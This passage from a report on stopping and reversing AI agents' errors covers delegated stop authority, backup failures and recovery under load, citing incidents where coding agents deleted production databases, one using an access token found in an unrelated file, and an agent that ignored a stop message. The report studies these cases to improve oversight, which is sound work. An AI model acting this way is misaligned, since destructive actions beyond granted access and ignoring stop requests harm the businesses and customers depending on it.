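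These precautions also take time during an emergency. Facebook acknowledged that its protections against intruders had slowed the recovery, but judged the trade-off worthwhile because it expected such outages to be rare. A company whose agents make serious errors every month could reasonably make its emergency account quicker to access.

### Who may act

Google's exercises also showed that a system can work while the people with authority to approve requests are unavailable. During a simulated earthquake, an approvals system for internal business moved successfully to another location. But the approvers were in Mountain View and unavailable, as Krishnan reported in Communications of the ACM. Nobody else could appoint substitutes, because only the approvers could change the approval chain.

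In another exercise, Google simulated a long power cut at a data centre. Staff there had to buy a large amount of diesel for the generators without the usual approvers at headquarters. Google had a documented process for emergency spending, but the staff did not know where to find it. They found an employee who offered to put the six-figure cost on his personal credit card.

A company that runs agents has to settle several questions of authority in advance, including who may stop an agent that earns money. The sales director may own the revenue from an order-taking agent, while the engineering team owns the software and the finance team handles its mistakes. Chatterjee, in the INFORMS column, calls this kind of fragmented accountability a root cause of risk from agents. If each team thinks another must give the order to stop, the agent keeps running. The company can avoid this by naming one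 owner for the agent and listing who else may stop it.

The authority to accept lost data belongs with someone other than the person who performs the restore. A database administrator may be able to restore the whole supplier table from the morning's copy in ten minutes, but this would erase every legitimate change made since then, and the finance department would have to deal with the consequences. The manufacturer could let her restore the table without approval if she can re-enter all the later changes from a log, and require the finance operations manager's approval if any would be permanently lost.

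Both decisions are harder at night. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised its alert about the Hugging Face agents at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, which was 5:03 on a Sunday morning in San Francisco. Responders began stopping the runs five and a half hours later, and the company's list of key events does not show whether the hour contributed to the delay. A company has to hold a drill at such an hour to find out whether its staff can act then. A deputy who can be reached by phone may still lack a login or believe that the decision can wait until morning.

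If an outside firm hosts the supplier-records agent, only that firm may be able to end the agent's task, and the manufacturer's managers can't give orders to its staff. The manufacturer can insist on a quick response only if the contract provides for one. The contract would need to name an emergency contact, set a response time, and state who may request a stop and how the firm will verify the caller. The INFORMS column recommends asking vendors what their systems can do and what controls exist. Krishnan's account of Google's exercises describes no test of whether an outside firm would obey an urgent instruction.

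The manufacturer can reduce this dependence by keeping the ability to block the hosted agent's identity in its own finance system. It could then stop new changes without waiting for the supplier, though it would still need the supplier to end the task and clear the queue.

### Authority delegated in advance

In the supplier drill, the clerk connected the alert with the agent at 10:18 but waited 26 minutes for the manager's order. If the clerk had been allowed to stop the agent, the company would have avoided 78 wrong records and nearly eight hours of repair work. A clerk with that authority might also stop an agent that is doing nothing wrong, so the company has to compare the harm from needless stops with the harm from delays.

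Let *p* be the probability that the agent really is making errors, *L* the loss from waiting for the manager if it is, and *C* the cost of stopping it needlessly if it is not. Waiting has an expected cost of *pL*, and stopping at once has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*. The clerk should stop the agent when:

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

With 78 records at six minutes each, *L* is 7.8 hours of staff time. If a needless stop wastes two hours, the threshold is 2 ÷ (2 + 7.8), or about 20 per cent. The clerk should therefore act even if three out of four alerts are false.

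The threshold for stopping an order-taking agent would be much higher if stopping it lost a lot of revenue. If *C* were worth 40 hours of staff time and *L* stayed the same, the clerk should stop the agent only when *p* exceeded about 84 per cent. If the clerk could instead block refunds but let the agent keep taking orders, *C* might fall to five hours and the threshold to 39 per cent.

The calculation assumes that the manager always makes the right decision after the wait, and that staff time is an adequate measure of both losses. It also treats *L* as fixed, although waiting causes a larger loss just before the payment run than early in the morning. A company could allow for this by giving clerks wider authority to stop the agent after 14:00.

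Staff with permission to stop an agent may still advise against it, as OpenAI's on-call staff did in June. An automatic rule would remove the need for that judgement. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend protocols that restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. In the supplier drill, the finance system could withdraw the agent's write access after 20 changes to bank accounts in ten minutes, and a person could then decide whether to restore it. But an attacker who learned the rule could send enough genuine-looking requests to trigger it and halt the company's updates.

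The risk of abuse depends on which powers the company delegates. A malicious clerk who can only pause the agent could disrupt business for a while, but one with an emergency account that can edit bank details could redirect payments. The company can therefore let many people pause the agent but very few restart it, change its permissions or use the emergency account. It should also review every stop without punishing staff for reasonable false alarms, since clerks who expect a reprimand will go back to waiting for the manager.

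### Repairs and retests

A repair to access or authority needs its own test, under the conditions that caused the original failure.

| Finding | Evidence | Repair | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's role allows more than anyone intended | AWS incident, by Amazon's account | Remove unneeded rights and require a second person to approve deletions | Use the agent's credential to attempt a forbidden change to a synthetic record |
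| The agent ignores a stop message | Incident reported by Yue | Provide a control outside the conversation | Ask someone who has not read the manual to stop the agent by phone during a long task |
| Credentials, sub-agents or queued jobs survive a stop | Government guidance; OpenAI incidents for credentials and leftover access | Use separate identities, short-lived tokens and a registry of agents | Start a sub-agent and queue a harmless job just before the stop, then check whether either can still act |
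| Recovery tools depend on the failed system | Facebook and Meta incidents; Google exercise | Provide a simple independent tool and an emergency account with its own login | Block the normal network and login service on the responders' computers, then have them correct a synthetic record |
| Approvers are unavailable | Google exercise | Name deputies at another site who can also change the approval chain | Hold a night drill without the usual approvers |
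| Staff cannot find the emergency spending process | Google exercise | Give each site a spending limit and a copy of the process | Ask the night shift to approve a small real purchase |
| A supplier may respond too slowly | Invented example; no exercise result | Agree an emergency contact and response time, and keep a local block | Call at night and time how long the supplier takes to suspend a test agent |

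One successful retest may not be enough. In Google's first exercise with its emergency communications plan, only one person found the plan and joined the right conference call. In the next drill, more than 100 people found it, and Google discovered that the line could hold only 40 callers. On another call, someone put the line on hold, and the hold music played to everyone else because nobody could remove that caller.

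## Why are some reversal paths missing or broken at first use?

A reversal procedure can fail the first time responders need it, even if they have working logins and permission to act. The backup may have been lost along with the data, the procedure may have stopped working months earlier, or the repair may cause new damage. The evidence comes from real incidents, mostly in 2026, and much of it from public posts by the people and companies involved. AI agents caused only some of these incidents, but the others are relevant because a storage system deletes the same data whoever sends the command.

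### When the backup shares the fate of the data

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and customers. On 24 April 2026, an AI agent, the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gave his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

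The agent was working in a staging environment, a separate setup for testing, when it encountered a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage, at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It found an access token in an unrelated file, with far broader permissions than Crane realised. The agent sent one request, and Railway's system deleted the volume in nine seconds without requiring confirmation.

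The backups were in the same volume. Crane quoted Railway's documentation: "wiping a volume deletes all backups". The newest copy he could recover was three months old. He contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, restored the old copy, and spent Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover anything newer.

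On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the restoration as apparently complete. Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, does not mention the recovery and treats the three missing months as a permanent loss. PocketOS therefore lost about three days of normal operation but probably little or no data.

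Railway disputes part of Crane's account. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes that the company keeps off-site "disaster backups" for every customer, in addition to any backups the customer sets up. He says the agent's request triggered a cascading delete that made PocketOS's backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard where customers manage their systems. But Railway's fix was to delay deleting backups as well, which suggests the request did more than hide them. Abdelwahab does not say which copy Railway used to recover the data.

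That question made little difference to PocketOS over the weekend, because Crane could not see or restore an off-site copy himself and Railway could not tell him whether recovery was possible. A backup that only the provider can reach helps a customer only if the provider's staff know how to restore it and can do so in time.

Railway also had a documented way to undo a deletion. Abdelwahab, in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, explains what happened when a customer deleted a volume through the dashboard:

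1. The software checked that the user was an administrator and, if the account used two-factor authentication, asked for the second factor.
2. It scheduled the deletion for 48 hours later and emailed the administrators.
3. If someone cancelled within 48 hours, it restored the volume.
4. If nobody cancelled, it destroyed the data on disk.

The agent used Railway's API, where deletion took effect immediately. In the code that Abdelwahab published, the software also deletes a volume at once if the request does not ask for a delay, or if it lacks the user's identity or the record of the change. An incomplete request therefore led to immediate deletion, which nobody could undo. It would have been safer to wait 48 hours unless an administrator explicitly asked for immediate deletion.

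Railway had learned of the gap eleven days before the PocketOS incident. On 13 April, a customer reported making the same API call in *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026). Two volumes were attached at the same location, which stopped the database from starting, so the customer deleted one but chose the one with the production data. A Railway employee replied that API deletions were immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window covered only deletions made in the dashboard. The reply did not mention off-site backups, and the thread records no recovery.

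According to Crane, Railway's chief executive responded to the PocketOS deletion by saying it "1000% shouldn't be possible". If he meant the deletion itself, he did not know about a limitation that his support staff had just explained to a customer. The April 13 incident had exposed the fault that a drill would have found, but Railway changed the API only after PocketOS lost its database.

In *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a reply on Railway's behalf confirmed to sungkhum that API deletions now have the same 48-hour delay. The delay protects a volume but not the individual records inside it. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a later customer, docrocket-mad, had run a command that deletes a group of tables and everything that depends on them. The volume still existed, so there was no volume deletion to cancel. A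 responder said that Railway could do nothing unless the customer had made or enabled backups, and that PocketOS's safeguards did not apply.

A company that wants a safer backup has to consider what could destroy the original and the copy together. In 2024, Google Cloud deleted the infrastructure of an Australian fund with $124 billion in assets, though no AI agent was involved. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024) reports that keeping copies in several regions did not protect the fund, and that it would have lost everything it stored with Google if it had not kept a backup at another company. An introduction later added to the article reports that Google Cloud took Railway offline on 20 May 2026 by blocking its account. A Railway customer whose only backup was at Railway might have been unable to reach it that day.

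Suppose the manufacturer in the supplier-records drill rents storage from a cloud company. Its choice of backup would determine which errors it could survive:

| Where the other copy is | Agent overwrites records | Agent deletes the volume | Cloud company deletes the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live replica in another region | Lost, because the replica receives the same changes | Usually survives | Lost |
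| Snapshot in the same volume | Survives | Lost | Lost |
| Backup elsewhere in the same account | Survives | Survives unless the deletion extends to backups | Lost |
| Backup at another company | Survives | Survives | Survives |

Even a backup at another company is safe only if the agent cannot get credentials that allow deleting it. PocketOS's agent found its token by searching files, so PocketOS would have to check everything the agent can read for such credentials.

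To test for shared failure, staff can create a volume of synthetic records, back it up exactly as in production, delete it with a credential like the agent's, and try to restore the records using only what is left. They should repeat the test through every route the credential allows, because Railway's undo worked through the dashboard but not the API. If the recovery plan depends on the provider, they should also ask its support staff to recover the volume and time the response.

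A test like this on an empty project would have shown PocketOS that a single API call removed both the volume and its visible backups. But running the test with the token the agent found would have been dangerous, because a mistyped volume number could have deleted the production database. Before testing, the company should create a credential that works only in the test project and check that production rejects it.

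### When a procedure decays unnoticed

Staff rarely need a backup, so it can fail without disrupting their daily work. In October 2026, the Swedish broadcaster TV4 announced that it would have to re-edit a whole season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* because the finished edit had disappeared. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* cites the newspaper Aftonbladet, whose sources said the production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent deleted the season. The sources estimated the loss at several hundred days of work.

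TV4 denies that an AI agent was responsible for the deletion. It first blamed a technical failure and later said its investigation had found a "human factor" at Mastiff, according to The Insider's Russian-language report, *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reported on 19 October that TV4 still rejected the AI explanation. The case is therefore weak evidence about AI agents but better evidence about backups, since TV4's programme director said the main problem was that Mastiff's backup had not worked.

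The raw footage survived, so editors could make the season again, but they could not restore it because the footage does not contain the thousands of decisions about what to cut and in what order. TV4 moved the premiere from 22 November to an unspecified date in 2027, a delay of at least 40 days. In The Insider's account, TV4 does not say when the backup stopped working, whether it had ever worked, or how Mastiff has repaired it. Decay is a plausible explanation, but Mastiff could also have set up the backup incorrectly from the start.

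A clearer example of decay is the destruction of a personal website, which its developer described on Reddit in July 2026. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) summarises the post in Russian, and the details rest on the developer's account alone. The developer had connected the model Claude Opus 5 directly to the site's live database at Supabase, a hosting service, and allowed it to run commands and fix problems. Within ten minutes, the model had reset all 22 tables, erasing users, reviews and almost 130 entries about software tools.

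The site used Prisma, a program that manages a database's structure. Developers who use Prisma keep a folder of migrations, which are instructions for each change to that structure. Replaying them in order should rebuild an empty database with all the right tables. But this site's folder was out of date and had no instructions for two tables, which held blog posts and access keys, so Prisma's replay did not restore them even as empty tables. The website had worked with both tables in place, so the developer had no reason to check the folder during ordinary use.

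The developer recovered most of the information from backups and other sources, but had to rebuild the site and refill its database. Antipov does not say how long this took. The stale folder would have caused the same problem if a person had erased the database or a disk had failed.

A backup can also be intact while the restoration procedure fails. In a Railway support thread, *Postgres backup restore creates volume that never attaches, then is garbage-collected*, a customer with an empty production database reported having daily backups of about 1.1 GB each. The customer tried to restore one through both the dashboard and the API. Each time, Railway created a new volume that never connected to the database service, and an automatic cleanup removed it about 20 minutes later. Checking only that the backup files existed would not have revealed this problem. The customer asked staff to restore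 the backup and to preserve the copies in the meantime, and Railway later marked the thread as solved.

To find this kind of decay, staff need to restore the data into an empty, isolated environment and try to use it. For the website, the developer could have built a blank database from the migration folder and compared its tables with those in the live database. This would have shown within minutes that two tables were missing. At Mastiff, an editor could have tried to open a finished episode from the backup on a computer with no connection to the production server. The company should then record the date of the last successful restoration, because the date of the last backup job shows only that the job ran.

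How often a company runs these tests also affects how long it has to keep its backups. Suppose the manufacturer keeps each daily backup for 30 days and tests a restoration every 90 days. If the backup job starts writing unusable files ten days after a test, the last good copy expires on day 40. The manufacturer then has no usable backup for 50 days, and does not find out until the next test.

More generally, let *R* be the number of days the company keeps each backup and *I* the interval between tests, with *I* longer than *R*. If the job is equally likely to break on any day, the chance that every good copy has expired by the next test is:

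(*I* − *R*) / *I*

For the manufacturer, this is (90 − 30) ÷ 90, or about 67 per cent. If it tested every 30 days, or kept backups for 90 days, at least one good copy would still exist when the test exposed the fault. An old copy may be of limited use, as PocketOS's was, but staff can combine it with other records.

### When the repair causes damage of its own

Three of the deletions above began as attempts to fix something else. PocketOS's agent was trying to resolve a credential mismatch, antjanlaban was trying to get a database to start, and Claude Opus 5 had permission to repair the website's database structure. In each case, the command worked as designed but on the wrong target. Responders trying to undo an agent's error run the same kinds of commands, often in a hurry and with more powerful logins.

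The Prisma command looks harmless. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a database's structure. For some comparisons, Prisma needs a "shadow database", a disposable database that it empties and rebuilds from the migration folder. The agent gave the live database's address for the shadow database, so Prisma emptied the live database. A database administrator who wanted to see what an agent had changed might run a similar comparison before repairing anything.

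Prisma has since changed its design. Version 8 has no reset command or shadow database, and it verifies each step of a migration, according to *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026). This removes a way for agents and people to make the mistake. A company using an older version would still have to give its comparison tool a login that cannot change the live database.

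Restoring the right database can also cause harm if other systems have changed since the backup was made. When PocketOS restored its three-month-old copy, customers who had joined after the copy was made lost their accounts, but Stripe, the company's payment service, continued to bill them. Crane expected the mismatch to take weeks to clean up. Someone who tested only whether the database started and accepted logins from older customers would have missed it.

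By the time the newer data was recovered, PocketOS's customers had gone back to work using the old copy, so the recovered database would have lacked whatever they had entered since. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab describes how PocketOS combined the two copies.

Suppose a rental company had entered 200 bookings over that weekend. It had reconstructed 120 of them from emails, and these were also in the recovered database, while the other 80 were new. Restoring only the recovered database would lose the 80 new bookings, but adding all 200 to it would create 120 duplicates. Staff would need to match the bookings by payment number and review the rest.

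A useful test of a reversal step therefore examines everything it changes, including records that were already correct. The manufacturer could run the test on a copy of its finance system connected to a simulated payment service. Staff would save the full state before and after the restoration, list every difference, and explain each one. They could also add new suppliers after the restore point to check whether the simulated service would still charge or pay a supplier whose record had disappeared.

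They should also interrupt the repair and start it again. Suppose the restoration script corrects each of the 195 wrong records by swapping the current bank details with the old details in the change log. If it crashes after 100 records and the administrator reruns it from the beginning, the second run swaps the first 100 back to the wrong accounts and corrects the other 95. An administrator who saw "195 records updated" might think the repair was complete.

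The script in the planned drill changes only records that still hold the agent's value, so a second run would correct just the remaining 95. But staff would have to interrupt the script and run it again to know that this check works, because a single uninterrupted run gives the right result with or without it.

Restoring an earlier version of an agent calls for the same kind of test. Suppose the manufacturer's known-good prompt tells the agent to write new bank details in a field called "account 2", which holds proposed changes awaiting approval. The finance team later starts using that field for live payments and updates the prompt to match. If an engineer then restores the old prompt in response to an unrelated fault, the agent will send unapproved bank details straight to the payment system. The engineer would have to run the old version with the current tools and synthetic records, and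 check where its changes go, before relying on it.

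## Why do working reversal paths fail under load?

A company that can reliably reverse one of an agent's actions may still fail to reverse thousands. The evidence comes from outages at Atlassian and Google that AI agents did not cause, from laboratory tests on overloaded systems, and from calculations with invented figures.

The calculations use an online shop that runs 40 copies of a customer service agent. A faulty prompt makes each copy add an undeserved £10 credit to five customer accounts a minute. After 100 minutes, 20,000 accounts have the wrong balance. A clerk can remove a credit in one minute, so the reversal path works. But one clerk working without a break would need almost 14 days to remove all 20,000.

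### Restoring one customer and restoring hundreds

Atlassian makes Jira, a tool for tracking work, and Confluence, a tool for sharing documents. On 5 April 2022, its engineers ran a script to remove an obsolete app from customers' sites. According to the post-incident review by Atlassian (2022), the team that requested the deletion had supplied the identifiers of entire sites instead of those of the app. The deletion tool accepted either kind without a warning. Between 07:38 and 08:01 UTC, the script deleted 883 sites belonging to 775 customers. An earlier run on 30 sites had worked because its list contained the right identifiers.

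Atlassian identified the cause by 08:53, but some customers waited up to 14 days to get their sites back. The company missed its recovery time objective, for which the review gives no figure. It met its target of losing no more than an hour of data.

Atlassian already knew how to restore a single site, and regularly did so for customers who had deleted their own data. It could also return any one data store to an earlier point, or restore all its customers to a new environment. But it could not quickly restore several hundred customers into an environment that others were still using. Each data store held many customers' data, so rolling back a whole store would have erased other customers' recent work. Engineers had to extract the deleted customers' data from backups and put it back piece by piece.

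They used two methods:

| | New sites | Original sites recreated |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | Create a new site with new identifiers and move the old data into it | Recreate the deleted records under their old identifiers |
| Steps | About 70, mostly in sequence | More than 30, mostly in parallel |
| Time | About 48 hours per batch | About 12 hours per site |
| Period of use | 5 to 14 April | 14 to 17 April |
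| Sites restored | 112, with 53% of affected users | 771, with about 47% of affected users |

Atlassian estimated that creating new sites for everyone would have taken three weeks. The improvement was smaller than the site counts suggest because the first 112 sites had far more users on average. Recreating the original sites restored access for almost as many users in four days as creating new ones had in ten.

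Once the engineers could restore data faster, checking the restored sites became a bottleneck. Atlassian organised more than 450 support engineers into round-the-clock shifts to do the checks. In general, if the steps of a reversal path can handle *c*₁, *c*₂, …, *c*ₙ cases a minute, the whole path can handle only:

throughput = min(*c*₁, *c*₂, …, *c*ₙ)

Suppose the shop has to remove 20,000 credits and writes a script that can remove 200 a minute, but a person must approve each removal. If ten employees together can approve 20 a minute, the job takes 1,000 minutes instead of 100, and a faster script would not help.

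Some manual steps go unnoticed until there are many cases. Atlassian's script had also deleted customers' contact details, and most affected customers could not use the support form because it required a valid site address. An employee could have searched old emails for one customer's contact details, but Atlassian needed days to rebuild a reliable list for 775 customers from billing systems, earlier support tickets and other records.

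### Recovery traffic that overloads a service

Google had a fix ready quickly when its cloud services failed on 12 June 2025, but the recovery overloaded one of its largest regions. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reprints Google's incident report. The failure began in Service Control, which checks whether each request to Google's services has permission and is within its quota. At about 10:45 Pacific time, a policy change with blank fields entered Service Control's databases and spread worldwide within seconds. The blank fields triggered a fault in recently added code that repeatedly crashed Service Control in every region.

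Google had built a "red button" that could turn off the faulty check. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and had fully deployed the red button within 40. Smaller regions began to recover first. In us-central1, a large region, so many Service Control tasks restarted together that they overloaded the database they all read from. Google had to limit how fast new tasks started and send some traffic to other databases. Full recovery there took up to about 2 hours and 40 minutes.

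Google's preliminary report (2025) gives slightly different times: the incident started at 10:49, every region except us-central1 recovered at 12:48, and the incident ended at 13:49. Several products then took up to another hour to clear backlogs. In both accounts, us-central1 remained impaired long after Google had removed the original fault.

Service Control's tasks lacked randomised exponential backoff. With this method, a program that fails to connect waits longer after each attempt, and adds a random delay so that thousands of programs do not retry at the same moment. A script that reverses an agent's actions also needs randomised backoff if it runs on many machines.

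An overload can also persist after the event that triggered it has ended, if the system's response to the overload creates more work or reduces its capacity. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) introduced a framework for these cases, known as metastable failures. Google's report does not establish whether the overload in us-central1 would have persisted without intervention.

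Repeated requests are a common cause of failure under load. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a service that can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. Interference from another program cuts its capacity to 600. Requests time out, users' software sends them again, and the load doubles to 1,400. When the interference ends and capacity returns to 1,000, the service is still overloaded, so requests keep timing out and being resent.

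Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, including one they examined from inside Twitter. At least 4 of 15 major AWS outages in a decade were metastable failures. Retries sustained more than half of the failures studied. Engineers recovered from more than 55 per cent of them by directly reducing the load, for example by rejecting some requests. Some reports lacked detail, so the researchers had to judge whether a failure was metastable, and public reports mostly cover serious outages. The study therefore cannot show how often ordinary recoveries fail this way.

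The researchers also produced the failure in a laboratory. They ran a MongoDB database on three servers, with a client that repeated any request up to four times if it received no answer within three seconds. They then briefly reduced the main server's processing power:

| Processing power removed | Duration | Successful requests per second beforehand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 10 seconds | About 6,200 | Recovered |
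| 80% | 10 seconds | About 6,200 | Did not recover |
| 80% | 9 seconds | About 6,200 | Recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | About 4,200 | Recovered |

In the failed run, the client's attempts rose to about 20,000 a second while successful requests fell by about 90 per cent, to 600. The researchers restored the database's full processing power after 10 seconds, but it had not recovered by the end of the 500-second run. A company that tested recovery under the conditions in the first row would have had little warning of the failure in the second.

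Huang and colleagues give a condition under which a system always recovers once the trigger ends. Let *C* be its normal capacity, *w*ₗ the largest factor by which retries and similar effects can multiply the load, and *w*꜀ the largest factor by which overload can divide the capacity. The normal load *L* must satisfy:

*L* < *C* / (*w*ₗ × *w*꜀)

If each request can have at most two retries, *w*ₗ is 3. If retries are unlimited, no normal load is safe by this rule.

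Suppose the shop's account system can handle 1,000 requests a minute, customers normally send 700, and their apps retry each failed request once. With *w*ₗ = 2 and no loss of capacity, the safe load is below 500, so the shop is already vulnerable. If the script tries to remove 500 credits a minute, the total load reaches 1,200. Requests time out, and retries can raise the customers' own traffic to 1,400. The system would then still be overloaded after staff stopped the script, so they would have to turn off the retries, reject some requests or add capacity.

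They can avoid the overload by keeping the script within the spare capacity:

extra load + lost capacity < *C* − *L*

The shop has 300 requests a minute to spare. If each removal takes one request, a limit of 200 removals a minute leaves some margin, and the script finishes in 100 minutes. But if each removal takes three requests, to read the balance, change it and check the result, the same limit would add 600 requests a minute and overload the system.

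Staff may need to delay recovery even after the underlying fault is gone. On 20 October 2026, a UK data centre lost power, and Google (2026) reported that workloads moving away from it saturated neighbouring zones. Power returned to the data halls at 08:20 local time, but many storage devices had shut down abruptly and were still repairing themselves. Responders held back services that would have added work to this storage before it was ready. They began gradually readmitting traffic at 11:45, and Google's cloud services became fully available at 12:11.

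### Reversals that must happen in order

Some reversals have to wait for others. Atlassian's new sites had new identifiers, but many systems had stored the old ones, so engineers had to update those records and coordinate with third-party app vendors for each site. Reusing the old identifiers eliminated more than half of the steps and let engineers do more of the remaining steps in parallel.

Extra staff cannot shorten a chain of steps that have to follow one another. If *W* is the total amount of work, *s* the number of people and *D* the time needed for the longest chain, then:

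reversal time ≥ max(*W*/*s*, *D*)

Suppose the shop discovers the credits in the evening, after its finance system has produced 12 hourly reports. Each report starts from the closing balance of the one before, so the shop has to recalculate them in order. At 20 minutes per report, the corrections will take at least four hours, however many people the shop assigns to them.

The sequence of reversals matters across agents too. Perera and colleagues point out that when an agent fails, other agents may already have used its output, which can make their actions invalid as well. In the shop, one agent may have added a credit and another may have accepted an order paid for with that credit. If staff remove the credit first, the account may go below zero, or the software may refuse the change. Staff have to decide what to do about the order before they correct the balance.

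A clerk who handles one account can see both the credit and the order in its history, but a script that handles 20,000 accounts needs a record of which actions depended on which. RAC, the recovery software by Perera and colleagues, works backwards through its log of tool calls. If the shop put all 40 agents' calls in a single log, every customer would have to wait for unrelated reversals. But reversing each agent's log separately could miss an order that one agent accepted because of a credit from another. To run reversals in parallel safely, the shop would need to link each order to the credit that helped pay for it.

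Parallel repairs can also block one another. Suppose one process locks Ms Adler's account and then needs a shared order, while another locks the order and then needs her account. Each waits for the other. Many databases detect this and cancel one of the changes, so the script must be able to retry that change without removing the credit twice. The processes avoid this problem if they all lock records in the same sequence.

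A service can fail again if it recovers before the systems it needs, as happened in Google's October 2026 outage. About 45 per cent of customers' instances of Looker, a data analysis product, stopped responding. Engineers restarted Looker's messaging software and reduced the share to about 15 per cent within about two hours of the start of the outage. Problems in another service that Looker depended on then raised the share to about 35 per cent, and Looker returned to normal only as that service recovered.

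### New work during the repair

Customers may change a record while it waits in the queue for repair. A large batch makes this more likely because its last records wait longer. If staff have *N* records to repair, repair them at a steady rate *μ*, and each record receives new legitimate changes at a rate *λ*, the expected number of changes to records still in the queue is approximately:

*λN*² / 2*μ*

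Suppose 1 per cent of the affected customers spend their credit each hour, and the shop removes 12,000 credits an hour. In a batch of 200 accounts, the expected number of customers who spend the credit before the shop removes it is about 0.02, so staff would probably never see a conflict. In a batch of 20,000 accounts, the number is about 167. The batch is 100 times larger but produces about 10,000 times as many conflicts.

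Limiting recovery traffic makes this worse. If the shop halves the speed of the script to protect its account system, twice as many customers will spend the credit before the script reaches them. Running the repair at night may be better, because there are fewer customers and more spare capacity.

The conditional updates described earlier can keep a script from overwriting new work, but only if the check and the change are one operation. If the script reads a balance, waits for a busy database and then writes the corrected amount, the new balance omits any purchase made in between. A test on an idle system may miss this fault because the gap between reading and writing is so short.

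Another option is to stop the new work. Atlassian froze software changes across its engineering department from 8 April until the incident ended, partly to avoid causing inconsistencies in customers' data. Google froze changes to Service Control after its recovery. A shop can't stop selling for several hours as easily as an engineering team can postpone a software release. It could instead block customers from spending the disputed £10 but leave the rest of their balance available, if its software can tell that credit apart from the customer's own money.

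### What AI agents add

Forty copies of an agent can give customers undeserved credits all night, whereas a person making the same mistake will eventually get tired or ask a question. The reversal also uses the same account system as the agents, so if staff contain only the faulty ones, other agents may use up the spare capacity it needs.

An agent may have done a lot of work based on an error before anyone can see it. In their study of 95 failed runs, Wang and colleagues found that the median error began 18 per cent of the way through the run, and the median gap between an error and its visible symptom was 67 per cent of the run. A problem was flagged in 31 per cent of runs, but no response removed the incorrect state. An AI model made these judgements, and most of the runs involved answering questions, so the figures may not apply to agents that change business records. Still, they suggest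 that staff should look for actions based on the error as well as the error itself.

Retries can also repeat a request that has already succeeded, because an overloaded server may carry out a request but reply too late. If an agent then words the retry differently, the duplicate check described earlier may miss it. An agent that switches to another tool after failed retries, as RAC does, could also remove the £10 a second time. RAC's pauses between retries reduce the load on the server, but they do not show whether the earlier request succeeded.

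Agents often work across systems that cannot complete or cancel a change together. Suppose removing a customer's credit means updating the account balance, the accounting ledger and the marketing system, and each update independently succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time. The full reversal then has a 99.7 per cent chance of success. Across 20,000 customers, about 60 will have at least one failed update, so their records may no longer match. If one of the systems becomes overloaded, the failures are no longer independent, and many updates may fail together.

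### Human workload

A larger batch also makes the procedure harder for people to follow correctly. Atlassian's review is the best evidence for this, though it doesn't compare error rates at different workloads.

Staff may have too many messages to deal with at once. Atlassian's customers contacted it by email, telephone, support ticket and LinkedIn, and through its chief executives. The company acknowledged that handling these requests in separate tools slowed its response. Google's engineers also received a flood of messages after the exercise that disabled their paging system.

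Interruptions also make it easy to lose track of which steps are done, particularly in a process with 70 of them. Atlassian changed methods partway through, so teams had to modify their scripts, coordinate batches under both methods and repeat earlier validation. It created a Jira project to track each site's progress across teams. The shop's reversal script should similarly record the status of each account, so a new shift doesn't have to guess which repairs are finished.

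Manual work contributed to a more serious mistake. Atlassian had planned to restore every customer's data to a point five minutes before the deletion, but for 57 customers restored early, it restored some databases to an earlier point. Atlassian attributed this to inconsistent policies and manual retrieval of backups. It found the problem in an audit after the restoration and recovered the missing data. The review does not separate the effects of haste or fatigue from those of missing procedures, but it shows that a restored site could reach its customer with a mistake that earlier checks had missed.

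Staff under pressure may skip checks to save time. In the supplier-records drill, the three clerks correcting records by hand would have missed the 16:00 payment run. If two of the six minutes they spent on each record were for checking, skipping the check would cut the work from 390 minutes to 260, and they would finish at 15:25. But if 3 per cent of the 195 corrections contained a typing error, about six suppliers' payments would go to the wrong accounts. A manager could avoid this choice by holding payments for unchecked records, or by having software compare each correction with the approved bank details.

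Huang and colleagues describe a Microsoft Azure outage in which engineers rushed out faulty code without testing it properly. They also found that people were directly involved in about half of the triggers they studied, including mistaken configurations and routine maintenance. These findings concern the causes of outages, so they are only indirect evidence about people carrying out repairs.

Practice may help when there is no time to read a long procedure. At Google's UK data centre, backup batteries were designed to last about five minutes. Staff tried to transfer the power supply remotely, but the control system blocked them, and the batteries ran out before staff could connect the standby supply. Google has since added manual steps short enough to complete on battery power, and it requires on-site staff to practise the updated procedure twice per shift.

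### Testing under load

After its outage, Atlassian committed to regular exercises that restore all products for a large group of sites. In a November 2022 update, it said it had reduced the number of services that can carry out deletions. An organisation that uses agents needs a similar restoration exercise, one that reverses as many erroneous actions as its agents could take before anyone stops them.

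The shop could run the test on a copy of its systems, with the same capacity limits as production and 20,000 synthetic accounts:

1. Replay an hour of normal traffic from a busy day. Include customers who spend the £10 credit and others who make unrelated changes to their accounts.
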